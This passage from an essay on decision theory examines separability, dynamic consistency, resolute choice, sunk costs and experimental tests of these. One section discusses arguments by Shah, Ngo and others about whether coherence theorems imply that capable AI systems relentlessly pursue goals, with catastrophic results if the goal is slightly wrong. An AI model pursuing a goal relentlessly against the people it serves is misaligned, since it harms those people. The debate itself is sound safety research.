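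Other experiments suggest that people are more likely to depart from their plans than to violate separability. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) found violations of timing independence, which requires people to choose the same way whether they commit themselves before a chance event or decide after it. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) studied people who dislike bets with unknown probabilities. Most violated dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both, but they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism, which here means ignoring the history. These results suggest that separability describes people fairly well in gambles, but they don't show that it is rational.

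### Why accept separability?

One reason to accept separability is that people use it to correct their own choices. Hammond recalls an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because it seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and he decides that buying it would be a mistake. He tests his choice by imagining that he had reached it in another way. The test works for him because he already agrees that the price of the car has nothing to do with what a radio is worth. Someone who thinks that a risk she has run does bear on her next choice has no reason to accept the test.

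*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), which uses "separability" for the independence axiom and its relatives, raises a more general objection. To call someone irrational by her own lights, we have to say which of her preferences set the standard. If they are her preferences among the lotteries still open to her, the common-ratio agent should take the £8 when she gets the chance, whatever she planned earlier. But she also still has her preferences among the lotteries that were open at the start. If those set the standard, she should gamble, and violating separability is no fault. Hammond's argument needs her to meet both demands, but neither standard supports both. If both sets of preferences matter, she has a reason to compromise between them, but that isn't a reason to change her preferences until they no longer conflict.

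I think this objection succeeds against Hammond's original argument, but a critic can still try to show that the agent loses something by anyone's standard. Gustafsson tries to show this for the Allais preferences in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020). People with these preferences choose $1 million for sure over a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million.

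Suppose a coin toss decides which of these two choices such a person will face, and her preferred option costs a dollar in each case. If she would still take it in either case, then before the toss she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and she pays a dollar whatever happens. The opposite choices would have given her the same chances and saved the dollar.

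The agent does lose the dollar, but Gustafsson assumes that at each choice she follows her preferences among the prospects still open to her. An agent who based her choices on the whole decision tree could keep the dollar. His argument is therefore better evidence against combining Allais preferences with separability than for separability. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* also criticizes Hammond's argument and replaces it with one in the style of a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

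### Why every tree?

Hammond's rule has to cover trees that nobody will ever face, because the proof constructs whatever tree each step requires. An agent who made only one-off choices could keep her common-ratio preferences without any problem. Some departures from expected utility also satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability under special conditions. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) work out such a condition in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, for a rule that allows for aversion to unknown probabilities.

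But independence can be derived from far fewer trees. Sarin and Wakker consider an ice-cream vendor whose profits depend on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. The tree can start with either the weather or the crowd, and the order shouldn't matter. They prove that if the vendor can work backward from the ends of either tree and always get the same ranking, her preferences satisfy independence. Working backward through only one of the trees doesn't guarantee this. So refusing to consider strange trees isn't enough to avoid independence, though a critic of expected utility can still refuse to work backward, since that procedure assumes separability.

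Covering every decision tree is also awkward if consequences include the past, because some tree would have to offer "abandoned a hull that cost 90" to a buyer who had never paid anything. Another difficulty is that people can't foresee every branch. Hammond (2025) addresses this in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, using trees that grow in ways the agent couldn't fully model.

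### Must the agent have complete preferences?

Hammond concludes that rational preferences are complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, but this follows from his requirement that the rule always accept at least one option. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behavior by a complete ranking, and Grilo agrees. For example, someone who can't compare two careers and picks one arbitrarily would accept either, so the two careers are tied in the ranking.

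The theorem is more demanding when we consider several choices together. Suppose she can't compare being a lawyer with being a musician, and a $100 signing bonus for the law job doesn't change that. She would accept either career, whether or not the law job came with the bonus, but she would never take the law job without the bonus if she could have it with the bonus. The ranking we construct from these choices isn't transitive. The law job without the bonus is at least as good as music, and music is at least as good as the law job with the bonus, yet the law job is worse without the bonus than with it.

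So she must violate one of Hammond's axioms. She might first be offered the law job with the bonus and, if she declines it, choose between music and the law job without the bonus. She may decline the first offer because she is willing to be a musician. If she then ignores that offer when making the second choice, she may accept the law job without the bonus, which is worse than the one she declined. She can avoid this by ruling that job out because of the earlier offer, but then her choice depends on the past.

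An agent who obeys the axioms therefore behaves as if her preferences were complete, even if they are incomplete in her own mind. She could settle each hard comparison arbitrarily and stick to the result, without judging that one career was better than the other or that they were equally good.

### Predictable regret

In his 2022 paper, Hammond starts from preferences between pairs of lotteries and asks whether they could guide an agent through every finite decision tree. He calls a lottery regrettable if choosing it would be a mistake that the agent could have recognized in advance. Bad luck doesn't make a choice regrettable, and Hammond treats the painful feeling of regret as part of the consequence. Preferences are "prerational" if some behavior rule for all such trees avoids regrettable lotteries at every node, given what is still attainable there. Hammond proves that preferences are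 prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, along with a similar condition for events with unknown probabilities. Given continuity and some conditions on how preferences relate across events, the agent also maximizes expected utility and gives every possible event a positive probability.

This version lets the agent revise her plans at every node, so breaking a plan is no longer a fault in itself. The common-ratio agent still can't satisfy it. If she takes the £8, then judged from the start she has a 25% chance of £8 when she could have had a 20% chance of £14. If she gambles, then judged from the choice node she has an 80% chance of £14 when she could have had £8 for sure. Whichever she chooses, her own preferences make the choice regrettable from one of these nodes. But prerationality already assumes separability, because it applies the same standard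 at every node whatever came before, so it can't give her an independent reason to ignore the risk she has already run.

Hammond contrasts his approach with a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls a way of choosing irrational for someone if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. A person who understands the common-ratio contradiction and still stands by both preferences is not irrational by Gilboa's test. She is still irrational under Hammond's approach, however long she reflects, because whatever she does in the tree, at some node she passes up a lottery she prefers.

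## Rational choice without separability

Hammond's verdict on the common-ratio agent assumes that she must judge each decision by what she can still get. Within two years of his 1988 proof, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen had each defended an agent who does not judge decisions this way. She carries out the plan that looked best at the start, which keeps her dynamically consistent but violates separability.

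### Counting a risk already run

In the common-ratio tree, the agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise she chooses between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. It helps to give her a definite way of valuing lotteries. Suppose she values a chance p of winning £x at w(p) × x, where w(p) is the weight she gives to that chance. She gives small chances their true weight, so w(0.2) = 0.2 and w(0.25) = 0.25, and she gives certainty a weight of 1. But she gives an 80% chance a weight of only 0.5, because she dislikes falling short of certainty. Then:

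- £8 for sure is worth 8, and an 80% chance of £14 is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7.
- A 25% chance of £8 is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, and a 20% chance of £14 is worth 0.2 × 14 = 2.8.

So she has both common-ratio preferences. Suppose she survives the 75% risk and has to choose. If she obeys separability, she compares 8 with 7 and takes the £8.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, has her calculate differently. As Cubitt and colleagues describe his procedure, she evaluates each option by the lottery the whole tree amounts to, seen from the start, if she takes that option. She includes the 75% chance of nothing, even though she has already escaped it. Taking the £8 then counts as a 25% chance of £8, worth 2, and gambling counts as a 20% chance of £14, worth 2.8, so she gambles, as she planned to.

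Let V(a) be the value an agent gives to a lottery a, let q be the probability of reaching the choice, and let z be what she would have received if she had not reached it. Under separability, she picks the option with the highest V(a), while under Machina's procedure she picks the one with the highest V(qa + (1 − q)z). The two rules agree for an expected utility maximizer, so they can disagree only for an agent who violates independence.

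The prize on the missing branch can matter as much as its probability. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma adapts an example of Machina's with 100 lottery tickets. If one of tickets 1 to 89 comes up, the agent gets a fixed prize. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million for sure and 10 chances in 11 of $5 million. Suppose she has the Allais preferences described earlier and follows Machina's procedure. If tickets 1 to 89 would have paid $1 million, she takes the sure million, because that makes the whole lottery safe. If they would have paid nothing, she gambles. Her choice is path dependent, since she has the same money and faces the same odds in both cases, and only the prize on the undrawn tickets differs.

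### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz distinguished two ways of dealing with plans that one will later want to drop. He was mainly interested in people who overvalue the near future. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen discusses this distinction and defends a third way of choosing.

A naive agent (Strotz's term was "myopic") picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will follow it. At the next decision, she picks again. A sophisticated agent works backward. She predicts what she will do at the last decision, treats that as fixed, and chooses the best she can get given her future behavior. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out.

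We can tell all three apart by adding an offer to the common-ratio tree. Before the chance event, the agent may pay 10p to commit to gambling if she reaches the choice. The fee lowers the value of every lottery by 10p.

| Agent | Pays the 10p? | At the choice | Prospect from the start | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Drops her plan and takes the £8 | 25% chance of £8 | £2.00 |
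| Sophisticated | Yes | Has to gamble | 20% chance of £14, less 10p | £2.70 |
| Resolute | No | Gambles, as planned | 20% chance of £14 | £2.80 |

The naive agent sees no reason to pay, because she expects to gamble anyway. The sophisticated agent knows that she would take the £8, and she would pay up to 80p to prevent this. Without the offer, the sophisticated agent would end up with the same prospect as the naive agent. The resolute agent gets the gamble without paying. The sophisticated agent ends up with exactly 10p less than the resolute agent, whether or not the gamble pays £14, and even if she never gets to make it.

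Machina's agent acts just like McClennen's resolute agent here, but for a different reason. When the time comes, Machina's agent prefers to gamble because her preferences still take account of the risk she ran, while McClennen's gambles because she planned to. The difference matters when people's tastes change. Someone who plans to have one drink may want a third after the second. He could still resolve to stop, but Machina's procedure doesn't help him, because his problem has nothing to do with risk. Resolve is harder to defend in his case, though. As Thoma points out, a person who resists temptation acts against what he now most wants. The common-ratio agent, by contrast, wants £14 more than £8, and £8 more than nothing, throughout.

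### Can a branch that never happened matter?

The obvious objection to Machina is that the 75% chance of getting nothing has passed. The agent can't change it now, just as the football fan in the blizzard can't recover the $12 he paid for his ticket. Machina replies that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant.

The comparison is between a survived risk and ordinary consumption, such as a large breakfast that makes a diner want less for lunch. The breakfast gives her a forward-looking reason to eat less because it has changed her body, but a survived risk need not change her. It may leave her relieved or feeling lucky, but she has those feelings now, and Machina's procedure is meant to apply even to someone without such feelings.

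A better comparison is someone who moves abroad after twenty years in one city because she wants a varied life, even though another year at home would be as pleasant as the last. She cares about how her life goes as a whole, and it is hard to call that a mistake. The common-ratio agent could care in the same way about how much risk a whole course of events contains. But she would have to care about this for its own sake, so the analogy doesn't fit her if she says she only wants money. Machina's best-known example, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, may owe some of its appeal to fairness rather than to risk already borne.

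It is also unclear where the tree begins. The agent survived other risks before this one, including the traffic on the way to the experiment. If risks she has already borne matter, it isn't clear why she should count only the 75% risk, and she can't work through every danger since her birth. Cubitt and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem. They gave each person only one decision for real money, because several paid decisions would have combined into a single larger tree. McClennen has an easier answer than Machina, because a resolute agent made her plan at a definite time and needs to consider only the tree she planned for.

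### The resolute agent's reason

McClennen's difficulty is to explain why the agent should gamble once she reaches the choice. She would take the £8 if someone simply offered her the two options. She did well to plan on gambling, which saved her the 10p cost of binding herself, but she keeps that 10p whatever she does next. So she seems to have had a reason to become resolute, but to have no reason to gamble now.

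McClennen defends resolute choice by arguing that if people who choose in a certain way do better by their own standards than people who don't, then that way of choosing is rational, and so are the choices it leads to. The agent can't reliably save the 10p unless she really is someone who would gamble. This is a good argument for wanting to be resolute, but it justifies the gamble only if a rational way of choosing makes each resulting choice rational. A critic can deny that, because people could benefit from being irrational if others rewarded it.

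Teddy Seidenfeld argues that the sophisticated agent made no mistake by paying, because she knew that she would take the £8, so gambling for free was never an option. Thoma answers that the free gamble was unavailable only because the agent insists on following her current preference at every choice. The resolute agent gives up that policy, so the policy needs its own defense.

### Are attitudes to risk ends in themselves?

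Thoma thinks both sides have failed to ask whether the agent cares about lotteries in their own right or only as a means to the outcomes they might bring. She argues that the case for separability fails either way.

Suppose first that the agent's attitudes to lotteries are among her ultimate ends. Then, as in Thoma's objection to Hammond, the sophisticated agent serves the preferences she has at each point, and paying to bind herself is no mistake. But this defence is far too permissive. If such attitudes are beyond criticism, no general rule about risk holds, including state-wise dominance, which even critics of expected utility usually accept. That rule says one shouldn't choose an option that turns out worse than another whatever happens. Someone with a strong enough desire for security could break it by preferring a sure but smaller prize to a lottery in which every prize is bigger. In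 Thoma's other example, a person tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. He could add extra candy if the friend on his left wins, without giving anything up, but he declines because he wants their chances to be equally good.

Suppose instead that only outcomes ultimately matter to her. The sophisticated agent has then made a clear mistake, because she is 10p poorer than she needed to be whatever happens. But she could have avoided it without changing her preferences between lotteries. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and likes them all equally. Thoma thinks it could reasonably either keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that yields 100 or none, although giving up 99 would be unreasonable. A desire for cookies doesn't determine how much risk to take in getting them, just as wanting money doesn't determine whether to take £8 or an 80%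 chance of £14. The agent may therefore gamble when she reaches that choice, against her usual preference, and save the 10p.

A defender of expected utility could reply that the toss gives the Cookie Monster 50 cookies on average, which is more than 40. But the defender can't assume that averages must guide a single choice, because that is what the argument from decision trees was supposed to establish.

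I think the dilemma counts against the claim that everyone must have separable preferences, but it gives less support to the alternatives. If only outcomes matter, the agent may stick to her plan, but she isn't required to be resolute. She may also take the £8, as long as she didn't pay to bind herself first. Machina's position is harder to defend on this view, because his agent seems to care about borne risk for its own sake. He would have to explain why that attitude is acceptable while a desire for security strong enough to violate state-wise dominance is not.

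### Other models in a single tree

An agent who violates expected utility can sometimes stick to her plans (dynamic consistency) without letting the past affect her choices (separability), provided the order of events matters to her. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) works out when this is possible for several well-known models.

Sarin and Wakker give the example of a company that decides whether to make a product, learns whether each unit will be expensive or cheap to produce, and then decides how to market it without knowing how large the market is. The company can work backward through the decision tree, or it can evaluate complete strategies from the start. Sarin and Wakker require it to use the same family of models both ways. They impose this requirement only on the tree the company actually faces, so the company may value a strategy differently if it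 would learn the size of the market before the production costs.

Their results differ sharply between models:

- Multiple priors: the agent considers a whole set of possible probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. She can use this model at every stage.
- Rank-dependent utility: the agent gives probabilities uneven weights, as in the numerical example above. She can do so only in the last stage and must maximize expected utility before it.
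- Betweenness: if the agent finds two lotteries equally good, she also finds any random mixture of them equally good. She can depart from expected utility only in the first stage.
- Weighted utility: the agent adjusts the weight of each outcome according to how good it is. She can't depart from expected utility at any stage.

The common-ratio agent can use the rule for rank-dependent utility. She uses her uneven weights to value the options at the final choice, which gives 8 for the money and 7 for the gamble, and then multiplies both values by the true 25% chance of reaching that choice. From the start, the plan to take the £8 is worth 2 and the plan to gamble is worth 1.75, so she plans to take the £8 and does so. However, she violates reduction, because it now matters to her whether she meets the risk in one step or two.

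The multiple priors model looks best on this list, but it also has a drawback. To make working backward agree with planning ahead, Sarin and Wakker combine every probability the agent considers possible at one point in the tree with every probability she considers possible at the others. She therefore has to ignore anything she knows about how the unknown probabilities are connected. An experiment on bets with unknown odds illustrates this problem.

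### What people do after surviving a risk

The theories predict different behavior, so we can test which describes people. If people with common-ratio preferences follow Machina's procedure or stick to their plans, more of them should gamble after surviving a risk than when they get the same choice straight away.

Cubitt and colleagues tested this with 377 people at the University of Nottingham, 144 of whom reached the choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14:

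| What came before the choice | People who chose | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| One risk, with a 25% chance of surviving | 50 | 48% |
| Six smaller risks, with the same overall chance | 46 | 52% |

The share who gambled fell slightly after a risk instead of rising, and the differences were well within what chance would produce.

A questionnaire afterward showed that many of these people were not maximizing expected utility; if they had been, the result would mean little. When the choice was between £18 for sure and a 75% chance of £30, 54% took the risk. When the researchers cut both chances to a fifth, making them 20% and 15%, 88% chose the riskier option. A second pair of questions produced almost the same increase. In all, 55% of the participants departed from expected utility, and only in the common-ratio direction.

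People who have just been lucky may not want to push their luck, and this caution could have canceled out an effect of the kind Machina predicts. Cubitt and colleagues expected six narrow escapes to produce more of this caution than one, but people gambled slightly more after six. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, only four of the 144 mentioned the past. One of them said, "I was lucky enough to make the choice".

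With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If we combine the two groups that survived a risk, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 23 percentage points less gambling than in the group without a history to 11 points more. This is consistent with a minority counting borne risk, but not with an increase of about 34 points, which is what the questionnaire found and roughly what one would expect if everyone followed Machina's procedure.

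Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Post and co-authors found that contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal* took different risks depending on how lucky they had been. But Cubitt and colleagues point out that lucky and unlucky contestants also have different prizes left to play for and receive different offers, so they aren't facing the same choice.

### What people do with unknown odds

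Bleichrodt and colleagues studied 157 people in Rotterdam. In the first part, participants bet on the color of a card from a bag of 100. They knew that 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The researchers classed 51 participants as averse to unknown odds. These participants bet on red, and then preferred a bet on "blue or yellow" to one that included red.

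In the next part, the bag held 200 numbered cards. The odd-numbered cards had the same mix of colors as the even-numbered ones, with 33 red cards in each hundred and the other 67 split between blue and yellow in an unknown proportion. Participants chose one color to bet on if the card was odd and another if it was even. They could avoid the unknown odds by betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones. If there are M blue cards in each hundred, this bet wins on M + (67 − M) = 67 cards out of 200, whatever M is. Betting on red in both cases wins on only 66.

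The researchers then announced whether the winning card was odd or even and let people choose again. If it is odd, the chance of winning a bet on blue now depends on the unknown M, while a bet on red still has a known 33% chance. Someone who dislikes unknown odds and considers only what can still happen should switch to red, which breaks her plan. If she sticks to blue, she keeps the plan but chooses differently from how she chose with the first bag, when she had no history.

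Among those averse to unknown odds, 47% broke dynamic consistency and 26% broke history independence. The pattern is clearer among the 22 of them who had chosen the blue-and-yellow combination. After the announcement, 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan. Dominiak and co-authors had earlier asked people to imagine receiving such information, and also found them more likely to break dynamic consistency than history independence.

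Even the 26% may overstate how much people looked back. Among people who were neutral about unknown odds, and so had no reason to treat the two situations differently, 21% also broke history independence, perhaps largely through carelessness or changes of mind. But 47% of the averse group broke dynamic consistency, compared with 21% of the neutral group.

The results also show a drawback of the multiple priors model. Of the 19 averse people who satisfied both principles, 18 had bet on red both times, although this gave them a lower chance of winning. An agent who used the model in the way that makes it consistent would do the same, because she would have to allow that the odd cards might have a different mix from the even ones, even though she knows they don't. In the worst case, the blue-and-yellow combination would then have only one winning card, and red would look much better. Bleichrodt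 and colleagues suspect that the participants were instead taking a shortcut, since the better bet was harder to work out and its advantage was worth only 5 cents.

Participants also didn't know that they would get to choose again, so they couldn't be sophisticated about the second choice. A resolute person might not feel bound by a plan she made without knowing she could revise it. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people spontaneously look back than of whether they can stick to a plan.

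### From behavior to rationality

Results like these do little to undermine McClennen's position, because even if most people turned out to be naive, he could say that they would do better to become resolute.

The experiments are more awkward for Machina, because his defense partly depends on what people care about. He says that agents who violate expected utility needn't break their plans, since the risks they have borne still matter to them. Many of the people in Nottingham had the preferences he set out to defend, but very few of them seemed to give any weight to a real risk they had just survived. His claim may still be true of some possible agent.

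## Describing the past as part of the outcome

A scholar has spent ten years on a dictionary of a dialect and needs one more year to finish it. A rival has just published an equally good one, so hers will help nobody. She would drop the manuscript if she had inherited it from a colleague in this state, but she carries on because the ten years were her own. No utility function fits both choices if the only outcomes are "the dictionary gets finished" and "it doesn't". But she could say that she wants to finish the dictionary she gave ten years to, and finishing an inherited manuscript wouldn't achieve that.

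This move is called redescription. It puts a fact about the past into the description of the outcome. The scholar's preferences then become:

u(finish, ten years given) > u(stop, ten years given)

u(finish, inherited) < u(stop, inherited).

These inequalities can't contradict each other, because they involve four different outcomes. Her choice is still path dependent in the sense defined at the start, since the future world-states are the same in both cases, but she now maximizes a utility function. She also satisfies separability. So did the boat buyer once we counted the price of her hull as part of a consequence, which Hammond allows.

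### One treat and two children

Machina's example of the mother shows how much can depend on how the outcome is described. She has one treat, which she can't divide, and a son and a daughter who want it equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss. The son argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance.

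If the only outcomes are "the daughter gets the treat" and "the son gets the treat", and each has utility u, then the toss is worth ½u + ½u = u. That is no better than giving the treat to either child without tossing, so expected utility can't explain why she prefers to toss. After the toss, she has the same options as before, so separability would require her to toss again each time, and she would never give the treat to anyone.

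Machina keeps the simple outcomes and gives up separability. On his view, the mother still counts the chance her son had, just as his common-ratio agent counts the risk she has survived. The other diagnosis is that the mother cares about fairness, so fairness belongs in the outcome. If a child getting the treat after a fair toss is worth 1 and a child getting it without one is worth 0, then tossing is worth 1 and handing the treat over without a toss is worth 0. Once the daughter has won, giving her the treat is worth 1, and a second toss can't improve on that. The mother therefore tosses once and stops, without violating any axiom.

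Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a similar case that Peter Diamond published in 1967. An impartial official can give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If the good is worth 1 and the chance is worth 0.7, the toss is worth 0.7 for each of them, or 1.4 in total, compared with 1 for giving the good to either outright. Both diagnoses are compatible with this account of why the toss is better. The official could reject the rule that options are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands, or she could include the chances in the results. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open which diagnosis is right.

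The fairness diagnosis seems better for the mother. Machina's procedure treats her like someone choosing between £8 and a gamble, but that choice involves no one with a claim to a fair chance. The people in Nottingham gave little or no weight to a risk they had just survived, and fairness explains why most readers still find the mother perfectly reasonable.

The disagreement is also partly about what a utility function is for. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function instead. He grants that defining utility only over material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes, and he regrets that people use the same names for both projects.

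### How much an outcome can include

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between a culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, and a comprehensive outcome, which includes how the result came about. For example, the daughter having the treat is a culmination outcome, while her having it because she won a fair toss is a comprehensive one.

The way a result came about includes the options that the agent turned down. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss Sen's example of a guest who is too polite to take the largest piece of cake. She takes the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. This violates the basic consistency condition that someone who chooses an option from a set should still choose it when other options are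 removed. We can save the condition by distinguishing "the medium piece, with a larger one left" from "the medium piece, which was the largest". But the condition then holds only because it no longer applies, since the smaller set is no longer part of the larger one.

Baccelli and Mongin call such a defense trivial, and the scholar's defense is trivial in the same way. She satisfies separability because nobody without her past could ever face her choice. Baccelli and Mongin think that under a good redescription, the axiom and some of the agent's preferences should together imply the puzzling preferences.

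They also object that redescriptions are often incomplete. People who defend the Allais preferences sometimes say that getting nothing is worse after turning down a sure million, because of the regret. But someone who takes the sure million may also regret it, if she learns that she would have won five. The boat buyer's redescription is incomplete in the same way. She subtracts 0.2 from the value of abandoning the boat for every unit she has already spent on it, but she subtracts nothing from the value of finishing it, which would waste another 10. At the same rate, she would subtract 2 for that waste, so she should finish only if she has already spent more than 60, instead of 50.

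An outcome can even include things that never happened. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, imagines that you are about to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara. You want to slam the door if she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and otherwise to leave quietly. Game theorists usually take a consequence to be the sequence of actions that people actually perform. That sequence includes past actions, so a player who honors sunk costs can still count as caring only about consequences. For you to count too, the consequence must also include what Barbara would have done. The mother needs a similar addition, because her toss was fair only if the son would have won had the coin landed the other way.

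Perea therefore defines consequentialism relative to a stated list of consequences. He also proves that a player can rank her strategies purely by how likely they make each consequence, even though no utility function on those consequences fits her ranking. His example has three players who don't observe all the past choices. Under some further assumptions, a utility function always fits such a ranking if the player observes every past choice, has only two strategies, or has a single opponent and neither of them forgets anything.

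### Any behavior maximizes something

If an outcome can be a whole history, then every agent maximizes expected utility. Let an agent's policy be the complete rule for what it does after each possible history. The proof takes two lines:

1. Give utility 1 to every history in which the agent always follows its actual policy, and 0 to all other histories.
2. Following the policy yields 1 for certain, and no other policy can yield more.

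The proof also works for a boat buyer who finishes boats only on Tuesdays. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the same point more briefly with a utility function that gives everything the same value. Any behavior maximizes this function, so it makes no predictions that could be false. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret consequences, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

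Despite the proof, someone who already knows what she cares about can still use expected utility to decide how to act when she is unsure what her options will lead to. But we can't learn anything about an agent just from the fact that some utility function over histories fits its behavior.

### What this means for claims about AI

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, uses a version of this proof in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to respond to an argument about very capable AI systems. Such a system would presumably correct any inconsistency in its choices that made it worse off, at least if the inconsistency was simple enough for people to notice. So it should look to us as if it were maximizing expected utility. Many people conclude that it would pursue some goal relentlessly, with catastrophic results if the goal was even slightly wrong.

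Shah replies that a robot that only twitches also maximizes expected utility, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", though neither seems to have a goal. A slightly wrong utility function need not be dangerous. If it gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the worst result is a sore toe. Only a particular kind of utility function is dangerous, and the theorems don't show that an intelligent system must have that kind.

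Richard Ngo reaches a similar conclusion in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He considers a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She ends up where she began with $150 less, which is a loss if only her location and money matter. But she may like round trips, which her utility function can reflect if it covers whole histories. AI Impacts makes the same point with an example in which an airline boasts of having exploited its passengers, but the passengers aren't worried. Ngo knows of no theorem that requires utility to depend on world-states rather than histories. He prefers to ask whether a system is "goal-directed", and accepts that the answer involves judgment.

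*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. This is partly right. If we know that a traveler values money only for what it buys, and that she gets nothing from the journey, then spending $150 on the loop is a mistake. Coherence arguments can rule out behavior once we add assumptions like these, but the assumptions then need support.

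There may also be good evidence that AI systems will have goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that competition may favor agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, and that developers train AI agents mainly with numerical rewards. Shah himself rejects the claim that intelligence implies goals, but he distinguishes it from the claim that people are likely to build systems that have them.

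### Limits on redescription

The strictest limit allows only future world-states as outcomes. This rules out the scholar's preference, the mother's, and honoring sunk costs for its own sake. It also rules out wanting someone to read your book in each of the next thousand years, which seems a sensible goal. A state utility could still favor finishing boats that come with large receipts, unless we also ignore such traces of the past. A critic of sunk costs can accept both restrictions, but they assume the point in dispute.

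The philosopher John Broome proposes a more flexible limit. His rule is to separate two outcomes when it would be rational to prefer one because of some difference between them, and otherwise to treat them as the same. The mother can distinguish a fair toss from favoritism, but the buyer who finishes boats only on Tuesdays can't appeal to the day of the week. Honoring sunk costs can be defended this way if it is rational to care about what becomes of one's past efforts. The rule doesn't settle whether it is, and the answer may be different for a ruined weekend than for a war.

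Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" in Broome's rule ambiguous. If it means only that the agent's preferences are consistent, the rule excludes very little, because it is easy to imagine a preference that makes her behavior rational. If it means that she has good reason for her preferences, decision theorists can't apply the rule without help from ethics. Baccelli and Mongin also endorse James Dreier's objection that finding a preference that would justify someone's behavior doesn't show that she has it. A man who sits through a bad film because he hopes to get his money's worth isn't rational just because someone else might care about finishing what they've paid for.

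This suggests that we should distinguish outcomes only when the agent has a preference between them. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposals they consider, though they doubt that we can always find out what people prefer. Asking works for the polite guest, but it may not work for someone with Allais preferences, who may never have thought about her outcomes in the theorist's terms. With sunk costs, it helps to ask whether the agent would still continue if she fully accepted that she couldn't recover anything. If she would, this rule lets us count honoring the sunk cost as part of the outcome, even when what she cares about is foolish.

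Another possibility is to allow only simple utility functions. Shah expects that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple. Simplicity rules out most functions that just list what an agent does after every history, but not the boat buyer's function, which needs only one extra term for money spent on abandoned boats. Simplicity also isn't enough by itself, since a function that gives every outcome the same value is as simple as possible.

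A better test is whether one function also predicts what the agent would do in situations she hasn't faced. We have to fix the list of outcomes before we look at her behavior, or we could add a detail to the description every time she surprised us. Suppose the boat buyer has spent 90, and finishing now costs 45 instead of 30. Stopping is still worth −90 − 18 = −108, but finishing is worth −90 − 45 + 20 = −115, so her function predicts that she will stop, and it is the wrong function if she finishes.

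Honoring sunk costs can pass this test if the agent does it consistently, but it is less clear that people do. In the theater experiment, a $7 discount did not reduce attendance noticeably more than a $2 discount. A function that penalizes waste in proportion to the amount spent predicts a larger effect from the larger discount. We could replace it with one that depends only on whether someone paid full price, but if we chose it to fit these results, we would need to try it on other theatergoers before giving it any credit.

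## When continuing serves future ends

An agent with a state utility gives no weight to a past cost for its own sake, but it can still have good reasons to respond to one. Its past spending may be a clue to what a project is worth, help it overcome laziness or serve as a signal to other people. Economists and philosophers have used all of these reasons to defend people who seem to honor sunk costs, and none of them requires us to include the past in the description of the outcome.

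One way to test each defense is to imagine that the agent remembers everything she once knew, has perfect self-control and acts where nobody will ever find out. If her reason to continue disappears, it came from imperfect memory, limited self-control or an audience rather than from the sunk cost itself.

### Two books in a drawer

A publisher finds two half-finished translations in a drawer. His accounts show that he paid 10 for the rights to one book and 50 for the rights to the other, but he has forgotten why he wanted them. A good book will earn 100 and a weak one 40. At either price, half the books that agents offered him were good. He knows his own habits: he bought 80% of the good books at both prices, and 80% of the weak ones at 10, but only 20% of the weak ones at 50. By Bayes' rule,

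P(good | bought at 50) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

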